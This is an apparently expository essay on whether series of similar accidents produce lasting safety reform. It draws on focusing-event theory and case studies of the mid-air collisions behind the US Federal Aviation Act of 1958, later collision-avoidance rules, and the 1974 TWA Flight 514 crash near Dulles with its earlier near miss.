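# Repeated similar accidents as a route to lasting safety reform

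## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Governments often change safety rules after accidents. Some public policy scholars think lasting reforms tend to follow several similar accidents, which build up evidence and allies, and that the disaster that gets the credit is often only the latest of them. Popular accounts usually credit a single disaster. For example, they attribute the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, and the end of nuclear plant construction in the United States to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. This disagreement matters to people who oversee risky technologies, such as jet aircraft or AI systems, because they need to know whether anyone will act before a catastrophe.

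DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write in *During Disaster* that one-off events tend not to lead to new policy, which becomes possible as officials gain experience with the problems that events reveal. They add that the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions can count too. They base both points on a 2017 study of flooding by O'Donovan. Places that flood repeatedly have obvious reasons to learn from the last flood, but the flood evidence cannot show whether the same holds for a national aviation regulator or an industry with a handful of accidents in a decade.

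### Focusing events, windows and learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist. For his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he interviewed people in health care and transport policy to explain why Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will come together and a law can pass. Signé (2026) recounts in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that later scholars separated the moment when a problem is matched with a proposal from the moment when politicians bargain over adopting it, because many issues reach the agenda and go no further.

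A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a public problem. Kingdon used the term loosely, applying it to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as well as disasters. In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so that he could measure effects. He counted an event as a *potential* focusing event if it was sudden and relatively rare, if it did harm or pointed to greater harm to come, if the harm fell on a definable area or community, and if policymakers and the public learned of it at practically the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

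Slow disasters fit this definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not qualify, despite its effect on Congress and the press, because experts had expected something like it and it had no single location. But they also saw no sharp line between focusing events and indicators, the statistics officials use to track a problem. When cases rise quickly enough, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the count can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster would. A quick series of small accidents falls somewhere near the line between a focusing event and an indicator.

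A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Near misses let experience build up without deaths, but they rarely meet Birkland's last condition because usually only the people involved know about them. Incident reporting systems exist for this reason. They are standing arrangements for collecting accounts of accidents and near misses so that people can compare them. Even a frightening event that did little harm can support opposite conclusions. At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, so it was an accident rather than a near miss, but by all accounts it killed no one. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes how the nuclear industry went to Congress to present the accident as a success for "defense in depth", the practice of stacking redundant safety systems. Oil companies could make no such argument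 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and their representatives testified less often than before it.

Policy learning happens when experience changes what officials believe about a problem or its remedy. It differs from a change in the law. DeLeo and colleagues warn that new legislation after a disaster is not evidence of learning, because much of it only gives existing programmes more money without a close look at whether they work. Beliefs can also shift without a single disaster as the cause. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) give the example of tobacco, which over five decades people have seen as a popular product that brings in jobs and revenue, a harmful substance that individuals are free to use, a danger to the public, and part of an epidemic.

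A coalition is a group of people and organisations that work together over years for the same policy, unlike a crowd that gathers after an accident and then disperses. A lasting reform is a rule or institution still in force, and still applied, about ten years after its adoption. The ten-year threshold is a convention, but it has some basis. DeLeo and colleagues used some 25 years of data partly because policy change often takes a decade or more to show. No reform adopted since late 2016 can yet meet this threshold.

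### What a second accident adds

Kingdon argued that focusing events affect how people define a problem "in combination with other similar events". In a 2019 paper, Birkland summarises Kingdon's argument that a single event might seem like a fluke, while two close together may point to a worrying trend that deserves serious attention. A second event therefore adds evidence as well as attention, since it makes the first harder to put down to chance.

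Kingdon's own example is aviation. In his interviews with transport specialists, every mention of an air accident came in 1979, after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crashed at Chicago the following spring. This only suggests that repetition mattered, because the Chicago crash killed 273 people and specialists would surely have talked about it even without the San Diego collision. Birkland's example is the anthrax letters that followed within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, which made the two events together more unsettling than either would have been alone. But the methods were different, and the FBI later attributed the letters to an American biodefence researcher, so the trend people saw had no common cause.

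The attention that similar accidents attract is easy to combine, but a series must contribute something more durable to produce lasting reform. The literature suggests three such contributions.

A second similar accident is evidence that the cause is general. After a single crash, investigators may find a tired pilot or a badly fitted part, and a regulator can reasonably treat the matter as closed. A second crash by the same mechanism, with a different crew and aircraft, rules out most explanations specific to the first flight. The strength of this evidence depends on exposure, meaning the number of flights, hours or uses in which an accident could have happened. Two failures in a thousand flights are much stronger evidence of a defect than two in ten million. Each further accident also adds less evidence. Birkland observes that where accidents are common, another one adds little information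 because specialists have seen most of it before.

Lasting reform also depends on allies who stay organised between accidents. Public interest in a problem tends to jump after a disaster and then fall as people notice what the remedies would cost, a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. Opponents of reform know this too, and Birkland notes that they gain by delaying until the alarm has passed. A group that dissolves when news coverage fades will lose to them, but one that stays together will have members, committee contacts and a prepared case when the next accident comes. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental organisations testified before Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills.

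The remaining contribution is a remedy that somebody has already drafted. Kingdon held that an opportunity passes "if the ready alternative is not available", and windows close too quickly for anyone to design a good rule from nothing. Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), a conference draft that proposes to follow hurricanes and earthquakes over several decades, gives this as the main reason to study series of disasters instead of single events. Proposals that fail after one disaster stay, in a phrase she borrows from Birkland, "on the shelf", where officials can take them up later. They have already been debated, and their sponsors know the objections.

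The fact that a remedy was ready before an accident explains why it passed quickly, but is little evidence that it fits the cause. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of September 11, before the official commission on the attacks existed. Birkland points out that many of the act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. For a remedy to fit the cause, its drafters need to have learned something from the earlier events, so the order matters. There must first be evidence about the cause, then people who preserve it, and then a draft that reflects it.

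### Birkland's model of accumulated experience

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), a book on aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, gives the fullest account of how this might work. He distinguishes three kinds of change that may follow a disaster. People may come to understand the problem differently, legislators and agencies may change laws and regulations, or alliances may form and shift. On his account, awareness turns into new policy only when the news media cover the issue, it matters to a large part of the public, groups press it, and there are earlier policy ideas to draw on.

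A disaster can bring press attention and public concern within a day, but organised groups and worked-out ideas take longer to develop. They have to exist already, and one obvious source is the last disaster of the kind. In this sense, learning rests on accumulated experience. The need for existing groups and ideas also explains why the same sort of event can have large effects in one field and none in another. Signé reports a related finding from Birkland's 1998 work, that the effect of an event depends on existing public interest, on how clear its causes and harms are, and on whether groups are ready to mobilise.

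In this model, the groups and ideas need not come from accidents. They might come from a union, a university department or an ambitious senator. A single accident could then be enough, which would weaken the argument that repeated accidents matter, but not the argument that preparation does.

Accumulated lessons can also be lost. Birkland ends the 2006 book with Hurricane Katrina and what he calls the "unlearning" of lessons, and he suggests that September 11 damaged the government's response to the storm. A very large event of another type can thus displace what officials had learned from many smaller ones. In the 2019 paper he is more cautious about his earlier theory, calling it rather mechanistic and at best incomplete. He had assumed that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer, but it often leads to more explanations. He adds that when an event does leave less room for interpretation,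 reform may become harder, because compromise needs some ambiguity and defenders of the status quo may become more resistant.

### Alike in cause, in setting or in outcome

"Similar" can mean at least three things. Accidents are similar in cause when the same mechanism produced them, such as a faulty part or a gap in a procedure. They are similar in setting when they happen in the same industry, place or kind of operation. They are similar in outcome when the harm looks the same. In the strict sense, a series of similar events is two or more events that share a cause or failure mechanism, whether or not they do equal harm.

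Accidents can look alike but have different causes. The San Diego and Chicago crashes had a common setting and outcome, but a mid-air collision and an engine that tears loose from a wing call for quite different rules. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, it looked like the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, but investigators traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank. If officials had acted on the resemblance alone, they would have bought bomb detectors, which would not have prevented a fuel system fault. Events with nearly the same causes can also look different. A near miss and a crash may follow the same sequence until the last step, but hardly anyone connects them because their outcomes differ so much.

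School shootings show what happens when people cannot agree on the cause. The killings at Columbine in 1999, Virginia Tech in 2007, Sandy Hook in 2012 and Parkland in 2018 were alike in setting and outcome. After Columbine, Birkland and Regina Lawrence found, commentators and members of Congress blamed the availability of guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and thin funding for prevention, among other things. Congress responded more narrowly, with harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributes this partly to the Constitution, which limits what Congress can do about entertainment or local schools. But the case also suggests that a shared outcome keeps a subject in the news but doesn't show what to do about it, and that a series becomes useful for rule-making only when most of the people involved accept that the events have one cause. People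 compete politically to define that cause because it determines who bears the burden of reform.

### Other ways to explain the same reforms

If three similar accidents occur and a lasting law follows the third, the series may have produced the law, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

Reform may follow the last accident in a series simply because that accident was large enough. Warnement expects that an event must be big and rare enough to move both the press and Congress. The *Exxon Valdez* seems to fit this explanation, since a single spill led to a statute. Birkland argues that the spill would have shocked people less in an industrial region, where it would have been one more injury to the environment among many. This is awkward for the claim that repeated accidents lead to reform, because it implies that repetition can dull people as well as convince them. However,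 DeLeo and colleagues note that the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, which means that advocates and opponents were already in place. The spill's size seems to have prompted Congress to act, but others had already done the groundwork.

Reform may also have been coming anyway. Three Mile Island is the standard cautionary example. Baumgartner and Jones, two political scientists whom Birkland cites, traced the collapse of the American nuclear industry to the years before the 1979 accident, although many people believe the accident caused it. By 1974 a skeptical regulator had begun to replace the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job had included promoting nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones judged that the civilian nuclear option was by then already dead for practical purposes.

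Researchers' choice of cases can also mislead them. If they start from a famous reform and look backwards, they will nearly always find earlier accidents, because almost every serious accident has forerunners. A fair test also includes series of accidents that did not lead to reform, as Warnement rightly asks. The period of observation matters too. Birkland's early work looked for the effects of an event in the two years after it, which is long enough to detect a burst of attention but too short to detect the effects of a coalition that needs ten years.

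Still, the explanations predict different things. If an accident's size matters most, reform should track the harm done by the last accident, whatever came before it. If a trend was already under way, the law should resemble plans that predate the accidents, which should at most change its date. If the series mattered, an accident no worse than its predecessors can bring reform, and the influence of the earlier ones should be visible in the law's provisions and in who pushed for it. A real case may show some of each, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case. How alike were the accidents, and were they alike in cause, in setting or only in outcome? What did each one add that officials did not already know or have available? Who organised, and did they keep going between accidents? Did the reform last?

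## Three mid-air collisions and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and gave it control of American airspace. President Dwight Eisenhower signed it two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and three months after the second of two collisions between airliners and military jets. This timing fits the argument that repeated accidents lead to reform, but other facts complicate it. A presidential adviser was already working on the airspace problem when the Grand Canyon collision happened, jet airliners were about to enter service, and small aircraft had been colliding for years without much public reaction.

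### How aircraft kept apart in 1956

Pilots flew under one of two sets of rules. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot filed a flight plan, and controllers kept the aircraft clear of others on instrument plans. Under visual flight rules, which pilots could use in good weather, they watched for other aircraft and avoided them. Both kinds of flight used the same airspace, and controllers often knew nothing about the visual traffic, so in clear weather even a pilot on an instrument plan had to watch for other aircraft.

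According to FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an account of the Grand Canyon accident, radar covered only the areas around large airports. Elsewhere, controllers wrote each flight's course, speed, altitude and expected times on slips of paper and updated them as position reports came in. Milner and Garonzik (1983), in *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, an issue of the agency's staff magazine, explain that a controller working this way could not locate an aircraft to within five miles. Aircraft at the same altitude therefore had to stay at least ten minutes, or 30 to 100 miles, apart. As aircraft flew faster, the system could handle fewer of them.

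Several bodies shared authority over this traffic. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), a branch of the Commerce Department, ran the airways and employed the civil controllers. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. The armed services controlled their own traffic, and when they and the CAA disagreed about airspace, the dispute went to an interdepartmental committee. In one dispute, the CAA had committed to one radio navigation system and the Navy and Air Force to another, and in 1955 the committee studying the choice reported that it could not agree. Airlines put off buying equipment until there was a decision.

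A remedy had been available since 1948, when a technical commission recommended radar, new radio beacons and a single system for civil and military traffic. The Truman administration adopted the plan the next year, but the money then went to the Korean War, and under Eisenhower officials at the Commerce Department repeatedly cut the CAA's budget. By 1955, according to Milner and Garonzik, the CAA had the same number of staff as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. Congress had by then paid for only a fraction of the 1948 plan.

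### What the collision counts measure

Published totals for the earlier collisions differ. The FAA's chronology of its history (2022) gives 65 for 1950 to 1955, and Milner and Garonzik give the same number for the five years before 1955. The Vintage News' *This 1956 Mid-Air Collision Changed Aviation History Forever* (2022) gives 127 for 1948 to 1955, thirty of which involved airliners.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Midair Collisions* (2022), a year-by-year record that the board compiled in January 1961 and that is now online, is the best check on these figures. It covers every collision involving American civil aircraft, including small private planes. Its annual counts add up to 127 for 1948 to 1955, so that total is sound. They add up to 80 for 1950 to 1955, so the extra years explain only part of the gap between 127 and 65. The figure of 65 doesn't match the five years ending in 1954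 either, for which the board's counts add up to 59, and it may come from an earlier or differently defined tally. The figure of thirty airliners looks like a mistake, because the board lists 15 collisions involving an airliner for 1948 to 1955 and 32 for the whole period from 1938 to 1960. People aboard the airliner died in only four of the 15.

Two CAA engineers, Fisher and Howell (1957), studied what the ordinary collisions had in common in *An Investigation of Some Parameters Related to Midair Collisions of Aircraft*. They started from 92 investigations covering 1949 to 1954 (the CAB's figures for those years total 76) and analysed the 50 in which they could work out the angle at which the aircraft converged. All 50 collisions happened under visual flight rules, and 92 per cent in clear weather with unlimited visibility. Usually one aircraft was overtaking the other, and in many cases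 the shape of the cockpit prevented a pilot from seeing the other aircraft. About nine in ten happened within five miles of an airport.

There was plenty of evidence before 1956 that looking out of the window did not reliably keep aircraft apart. But it came from collisions of private planes near small airports, which killed a few people at a time, and few people took it as a warning about airliners at 20,000 feet, even though airliners could collide for the same reason.

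### From Cincinnati to the Grand Canyon

In January 1955 a TWA airliner and a company-owned DC-3 collided near Cincinnati, killing all 15 people aboard. Milner and Garonzik write that this accident, together with long delays and crowded terminals, convinced the White House that an earlier, reassuring report on air policy had been badly wrong. Eisenhower appointed a study group, which reported in January 1956 that the risk of mid-air collisions had become critical. On the group's advice, he chose Edward P. Curtis, a retired general, to draw up a national plan. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* dates the appointment to February 1956, but Eisenhower (1957), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Interim Report of Edward P. Curtis*, gives 1 March.

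The Curtis inquiry therefore predates the Grand Canyon collision, as sceptics of the popular story rightly say, but an earlier collision helped to bring it about. Congress had also begun to act. In the spring of 1956 Senator Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, held hearings that covered, among other things, the charge that the Commerce Department was neglecting the CAA. On 25 June a House subcommittee opened its own hearings on the federal role in aviation.

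Five days later two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart. TWA Flight 2, a Lockheed Super Constellation bound for Kansas City, had a planned altitude of 19,000 feet. United Flight 718, a Douglas DC-7 bound for Chicago, had a planned altitude of 21,000 feet. Over California the TWA captain asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and controllers refused because the United flight was in the way. He then asked to fly "1,000 on top", which meant staying at least 1,000 feet above the clouds and taking responsibility for his own separation from other aircraft. Controllers approved this, which put him at 21,000 feet anyway. They told him about the United flight, but nobody told the United crew about him.

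By about 10:13 a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports from both aircraft, which gave the same altitude and the same estimated time, 10:31, for crossing the same line over Arizona. Both flights had left controlled airspace, so the rules did not require him to warn anyone, and he gave no warning. The aircraft collided at about 10:31 in good visibility, killing all 128 people aboard. It was the deadliest airline accident up to that time.

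The CAB concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time but could not determine why. It listed possible reasons, including clouds, limited views from the cockpit, the limits of human vision, an effort to show passengers the canyon, and too little traffic information from an understaffed control system. It made no recommendations in its report.

Funding increased first. Within weeks of the collision, the head of the CAA had persuaded the Senate Appropriations Committee to pay for 82 long-range radars and hundreds of additional radio beacons, much the same equipment the 1948 plan had called for. The FAA's chronology shows CAA spending on airway facilities rising from $16 million in the 1956 fiscal year to $75 million in 1957. Some of that increase may already have been planned, since the study group had reported in January and the new fiscal year began the day after the collision.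 In August the civil and military sides also settled their argument over navigation equipment by combining the civil system's direction signal with the military system's distance signal. They had been negotiating a compromise before the accident, so the collision at most sped up the agreement.

In April 1957 Curtis proposed an interim body, the Airways Modernization Board, which the Eno Center for Transportation's *1957 Interim Report of the President's Special Assistant for Aviation Facilities Planning* describes as a mediator between the Commerce and Defense departments. On 10 May he submitted his final report, warning of "a crisis in the making" and recommending an independent Federal Aviation Agency. He also wanted all airspace above a set altitude reserved for aircraft under air traffic control at all times, whatever the weather.

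Congress passed the interim part quickly. Eisenhower signed the Airways Modernization Act on 14 August 1957 and named Elwood Quesada, a retired Air Force general, to chair the board. The board was to expire on 30 June 1960, and Congress stated its view that it should receive a plan for an independent aviation authority, as Curtis had recommended, by 15 January 1959. Before either of the 1958 collisions, the government had a design for the new agency and a date by which Congress expected the plan.

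### The spring of 1958

Plans for a permanent agency moved more slowly. *Time*'s *The Bird Watcher*, a profile of Quesada, describes the Curtis report as making "casual rounds" of some 70 committees and agencies until Monroney took it up. Meanwhile, regulators changed the rules in small steps. From December 1957 the CAA designated all airspace above 24,000 feet as a control area, but pilots could still choose to fly there visually in clear weather, so controllers could not guarantee to keep them away from other aircraft. In February 1958 the CAB tightened the rules on airspace set aside for military use and required waivers for training flights that broke civil rules.

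On 21 April 1958 an Air Force fighter struck a United DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing all 47 people on the airliner and both men in the jet. On 20 May a military jet trainer collided with a Capital Airlines Viscount over Brunswick, Maryland, killing the 11 people on the airliner and one of the two in the jet. Milner and Garonzik also cite a collision over Van Nuys, California, early in 1957. This was probably the collision between a DC-7B and a military jet, both on factory test flights, that the CAB classed as outside airline operations.

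In the CAB's record, five airliner collisions between 1938 and 1960 happened while en-route controllers were responsible for at least one of the aircraft. Two of these were in cloud. The other three, at Grand Canyon, Las Vegas and Brunswick, were closely alike. In each, an airliner on an instrument flight plan, in clear weather and away from an airport, collided with an aircraft from which controllers were not separating it. The Grand Canyon collision exposed a shortage of equipment and of rules for remote airspace. The two later collisions also exposed the danger of separate civil and military air traffic systems using the same sky. More radar for the civil system would not have given its controllers authority over a military jet.

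On 21 May, the day after Brunswick, Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency, and by the next day it had 33 co-sponsors in the Senate. Representative Oren Harris, who chaired the House commerce committee, introduced the same bill. The Senate Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce began hearings on 22 May (*Federal Aviation Agency Act*, 1958). The records in the Eno Center for Transportation's *June 6 1958 Cabinet Meeting on FAA Creation* show that Eisenhower's Cabinet decided on 6 June to ask Congress for the agency. A week later, Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress* (1958) opened with the recent collisions and asked for a law to stop them recurring. He signed the Act on 23 August. Congress could pass so broad a bill this quickly only because Curtis had supplied the plan a year earlier.

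The rule that dealt most directly with the cause of the collisions did not need the Act. On 28 May, eight days after the Brunswick collision, the CAB allowed the CAA to ban visual flying, whatever the weather, on chosen routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet. Five such routes opened on 15 June. This was the first real break with the principle that pilots should see and avoid each other. The old institutions could make this change under existing law, but they could not settle who ran the airspace.

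### Who wanted the agency

Monroney was the bill's main advocate. He had chaired the aviation subcommittee since it began in 1955, and the encyclopedia entry *Federal Aviation Act (1958)* describes him as a frequent critic of aviation policy and of the CAB in particular. He held hearings before the Grand Canyon collision and was still holding them in 1958. Birkland's account of learning requires this kind of persistence between accidents.

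The airlines had also backed reform early. In November 1957, five months before the Las Vegas collision, the board of their trade body, the Air Transport Association, passed a resolution in favour of an independent agency that would write safety rules and run a common civil-military system. The airlines had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, because they had ordered jets, and the existing spacing between aircraft would have wasted much of the jets' speed.

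The armed services had more to lose. An FAA history describes a growing conflict in these years between supporters of military and civil control of the airspace, and the Senate hearings considered what would happen to the airspace in a national emergency. The services won some concessions. The law listed the needs of national defence among the purposes of regulation, and the first administrator, Quesada, signed an agreement with the military departments on assigning their personnel to the agency. But the law also required the administrator to be a civilian, so Quesada had to resign his commission as a retired officer to take the job. Milner and Garonzik say the legislation passed both houses without difficulty, so most of the military resistance probably came earlier, in the years of stalemate over navigation equipment and airspace.

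The reform would change pilots' habits more than any other group's, since compulsory control takes away the freedom to fly visually in good weather. Their sharpest quarrels with the FAA came after it began using its powers. In 1960 the Air Line Pilots Association challenged in court a rule barring airline pilots from flying after their 60th birthday, and lost. That June, Eastern Air Lines pilots walked out because an FAA inspector had taken the third pilot's seat, and the strike spread to Pan American.

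### What the Act changed

The Act repealed the main aviation statutes of 1926 and 1938 and the interim law of 1957. The FAA absorbed the CAA, the interim board and the CAB's power to write safety rules. It could regulate civil and military use of navigable airspace, and it was to develop one traffic control system for both. The CAB kept the economic regulation of airlines and the investigation of accidents, so the agency that determined the causes of accidents no longer wrote the safety rules. Milner and Garonzik note that nobody else in the executive branch could overrule the FAA administrator on safety, which they call an almost unheard-of delegation of power.

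Quesada used the powers quickly. By the end of 1960 the agency had returned about 25,100 square miles of restricted or prohibited airspace to common use, although about 123,700 square miles remained restricted. In September 1959 it made the five compulsory-control routes permanent, and a year later it tested the same method across 120,000 square miles around Chicago and Indianapolis. The agency lost a source of safety information in July 1959, when Quesada ended a three-year programme that had given pilots immunity for reporting their own near-collisions, arguing that it had outlived its usefulness.

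### Whether the collisions caused the reform or hurried it

Many popular accounts explain the Act by a single accident. Kennedy (2025), in *When Did Air Traffic Become Federally Controlled?*, moves directly from the public outcry over the Grand Canyon collision to the 1958 Act, and the Vintage News article says much the same. Specialist and FAA accounts usually name more than one accident. *Air Law*, a law review comment on the Act, credits study groups with the ideas but says it took several major tragedies to make Congress act, and it stresses the two civil-military crashes of 1958. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* (2025) lists all three collisions.

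The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 killed 128 people and led to funding, hearings and a temporary board, but not to the law. The Brunswick collision in 1958 killed 12, and Monroney introduced his bill the next day. That timing is hard to explain unless the earlier collisions had already created most of the pressure for reform.

The case that reform was already under way is stronger. Boeing had more than $500 million in advance orders for its 707 by the second half of 1956, and the first American jet service to Europe began on 26 October 1958, two months after Eisenhower signed the Act. Anyone responsible for airspace could see that pilots closing on each other at jet speeds would have no time to react, so some overhaul was coming. In May 1957 Curtis had proposed to consolidate "all the essential management functions necessary to support the common needs" of civil and military aviation. Eisenhower's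 message of June 1958 used that phrase almost word for word, which suggests that the 1958 collisions had not altered the design.

The Las Vegas and Brunswick collisions did bring the law forward. Congress had asked for a plan by January 1959, and the interim board would have lapsed in June 1960, so a law would probably have passed in 1959 or 1960 without them. By that estimate, the two collisions brought it forward by between a few months and two years.

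The collisions before 1958 probably mattered more, although this is harder to demonstrate. The 1948 plan was sound, but without a disaster to prompt spending, administrations of both parties accepted it in principle and left it short of money for years. Congress then paid for much of it within two years of the Grand Canyon collision. Jets alone might eventually have forced the spending, but the study group, the Curtis inquiry and the money each came after a collision or amid growing worry about collisions. The most likely explanation is that growing traffic made the reform necessary, the Curtis report shaped it, and the collisions, including the almost forgotten one near Cincinnati, determined when officials took each step.

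### Whether it lasted

The FAA still exists and still controls the airspace, so the reform passes the ten-year test. The agency's independence, which Curtis had thought essential, did not last ten years. It ended in April 1967, when the agency became the Federal Aviation Administration inside the new Department of Transportation. The rule against visual flight at high altitude has lasted, and now covers the airspace above 18,000 feet.

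The Act did not end collisions. On 16 December 1960 a United DC-8 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over New York, killing all 128 people aboard and at least six on the ground. The same two airlines were involved as in 1956, but the cause was different. Both aircraft were under air traffic control, and the United crew had flown past the point where controllers had told them to hold. One of the crew's two navigation receivers was out of order, and they had not reported it. Within a year the FAA required pilots on instrument plans to report such failures, started a programme to fit jets with distance-measuring equipment, and limited speeds below 10,000 feet near a destination airport to 250 knots. It needed no new statute because, unlike the CAA, it could write such rules itself.

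Four later collisions happened in airspace the reform had not reached. They were below the altitude at which control was compulsory, where an airliner under control could still meet an aircraft flying under visual rules. In March 1967 an airliner and a light aircraft collided near Urbana, Ohio, killing 26 people. Similar collisions followed at Hendersonville, North Carolina, that July, killing 82, and near Indianapolis in 1969. In 1971, thirteen years after the law meant to prevent such accidents, a civil-military collision much like those of 1958 occurred near Duarte, California, when a Marine Corps fighter hit a Hughes Airwest DC-9, killing all but one of the 51 people involved.

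*Civil Aviation Midair Collisions Analysis* counts 296 civil collisions with 603 deaths between 1964 and 1972, or about 33 collisions a year, compared with 16 a year from 1948 to 1955. Private flying grew a great deal between the two periods, so these totals don't show whether the rate per flight rose or fell. In 1972, the only year broken down separately, two of the 25 collisions involved airliners. *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's investigative office, still described private pilots as needing FAA control only on instrument plans or in specially designated airspace.

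On 25 September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 approaching San Diego struck a Cessna from behind and above, killing 144 people, seven of them on the ground. Controllers had told the airline crew about the Cessna, and the crew said they could see it but then lost sight of it. After two wide-bodied jets nearly collided over Lake Michigan in 1975, the FAA had developed Conflict Alert, software that flashes a warning to controllers when two aircraft are on converging paths. It gave a warning at San Diego, but controllers took no action because they believed the crew could see the Cessna.

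On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. The Piper's pilot had strayed into the controlled airspace around the city's main airport without permission. His transponder, the device that answers radar signals, did not report altitude, and the controller did not notice him.

The year after Cerritos, Congress required airliners with more than 30 seats to have a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II by the end of 1993. Without help from the ground, the equipment exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates their distance and height, and gives the pilots an instruction to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) traces work on such a device back to 1956 and describes the collisions that kept it going as "widely spaced, but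 successive".

The three-decade delay had more to do with engineering than with a lack of public attention, since collisions had alarmed the public in 1956, 1960 and 1978. Earlier designs had stalled in a long argument over whether an airborne warning system was feasible. Milner and Garonzik reported in 1983 that the FAA's administrator had approved development of the system because of a new type of transponder, so the remedy was already taking shape three years before Cerritos. As in 1958, an accident gave Congress a reason to require something that specialists had largely worked out.

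Without altitude data from the Piper, TCAS could have warned the airline crew at Cerritos that another aircraft was near, but it could not have instructed them to climb or descend. The FAA therefore also extended the requirement for altitude-reporting transponders to the airspace around busy airports, and private owners had to buy them. By design, TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions close to the ground, where a sudden descent would be dangerous. The airliner that collided with an Army helicopter near Washington in 2025 was only about 300 feet up.

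## The 1974 Dulles crash and confidential incident reporting

The American system for confidential reports of near misses grew out of two flights to Dulles airport, outside Washington, in the autumn of 1974. In October a United Airlines crew descended too early over the mountains west of the airport, landed safely and told their company. Six weeks later a Trans World Airlines (TWA) crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain. The two flights count as a series of similar events in the strict sense because they shared a failure mechanism. Hardly anyone outside United knew about the first incident until after the crash.

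### Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Indianapolis to Washington National Airport via Columbus, Ohio. High crosswinds had stopped landings at National, so the captain and TWA's dispatcher agreed to divert to Dulles. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that examines transport accidents, reconstructed the rest of the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975).

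At 11:04 the aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, about 44 nautical miles from the airport, when the Dulles controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12. Pilots flew this approach using a radio beacon that gave direction and distance but not height. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer started down at once.

The approach chart's overhead view gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the leg from Front Royal, to the west, to Round Hill, a point on the approach path. Its side view covered only the last six miles and gave 1,800 feet. On the way down the captain noticed the higher figure and discussed it with his crew. He decided it did not apply, because the controller had cleared them for the approach and they were not on the leg from Front Royal.

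The crew meant to level off at 1,800 feet but drifted below that in turbulence and cloud. An alarm based on height above the ground sounded seven seconds before impact. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard.

The captain believed a controller who had him on radar would either wait until he was past the high ground to clear him for the approach or give him a minimum altitude. The controller expected him to follow the chart. The FAA's handbook required controllers to give altitude limits to "radar arrivals", but it did not define the term, and FAA witnesses maintained that Flight 514 was not one.

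The board split three to two on the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, which it attributed to unclear air traffic control procedures. It also found that the FAA had known of the confusion for several years but had not acted in time. FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no such misunderstanding, but the Air Force and TWA had both warned the agency that pilots might read "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without limit. The two dissenters thought the terms were clear enough, and blamed the controller for not giving an altitude limit and the captain for not following the chart or asking for clarification.

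The dissenters' view implied that the FAA needed to correct two people, while the majority's implied that other crews would eventually make the same mistake, as one already had.

### The same mistake six weeks earlier

The NTSB did not name the other airline, but *ASRS*, NASA's history of the reporting system, identifies it as United. In January 1974 the airline had begun to let its pilots report safety problems anonymously, with a promise not to punish them. In October a crew reported that a controller had cleared them for the runway 12 approach to Dulles when they had expected a different one. The captain looked at the side view of the chart, saw 1,800 feet and descended to it. The crew realised only when they went over the chart after landing that they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before reaching Round Hill.

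The high ground there rises almost to 1,800 feet. A crew that held that altitude exactly would just clear it, but one that dropped about a hundred feet lower might not. Both crews made the same mistake, and the outcomes differed largely because of turbulence and how closely the first officer held his altitude. Another airline crew received a similar clearance about half an hour before the TWA crash. Their captain asked the controller for the minimum altitude, accepted a radar-guided approach instead and landed normally.

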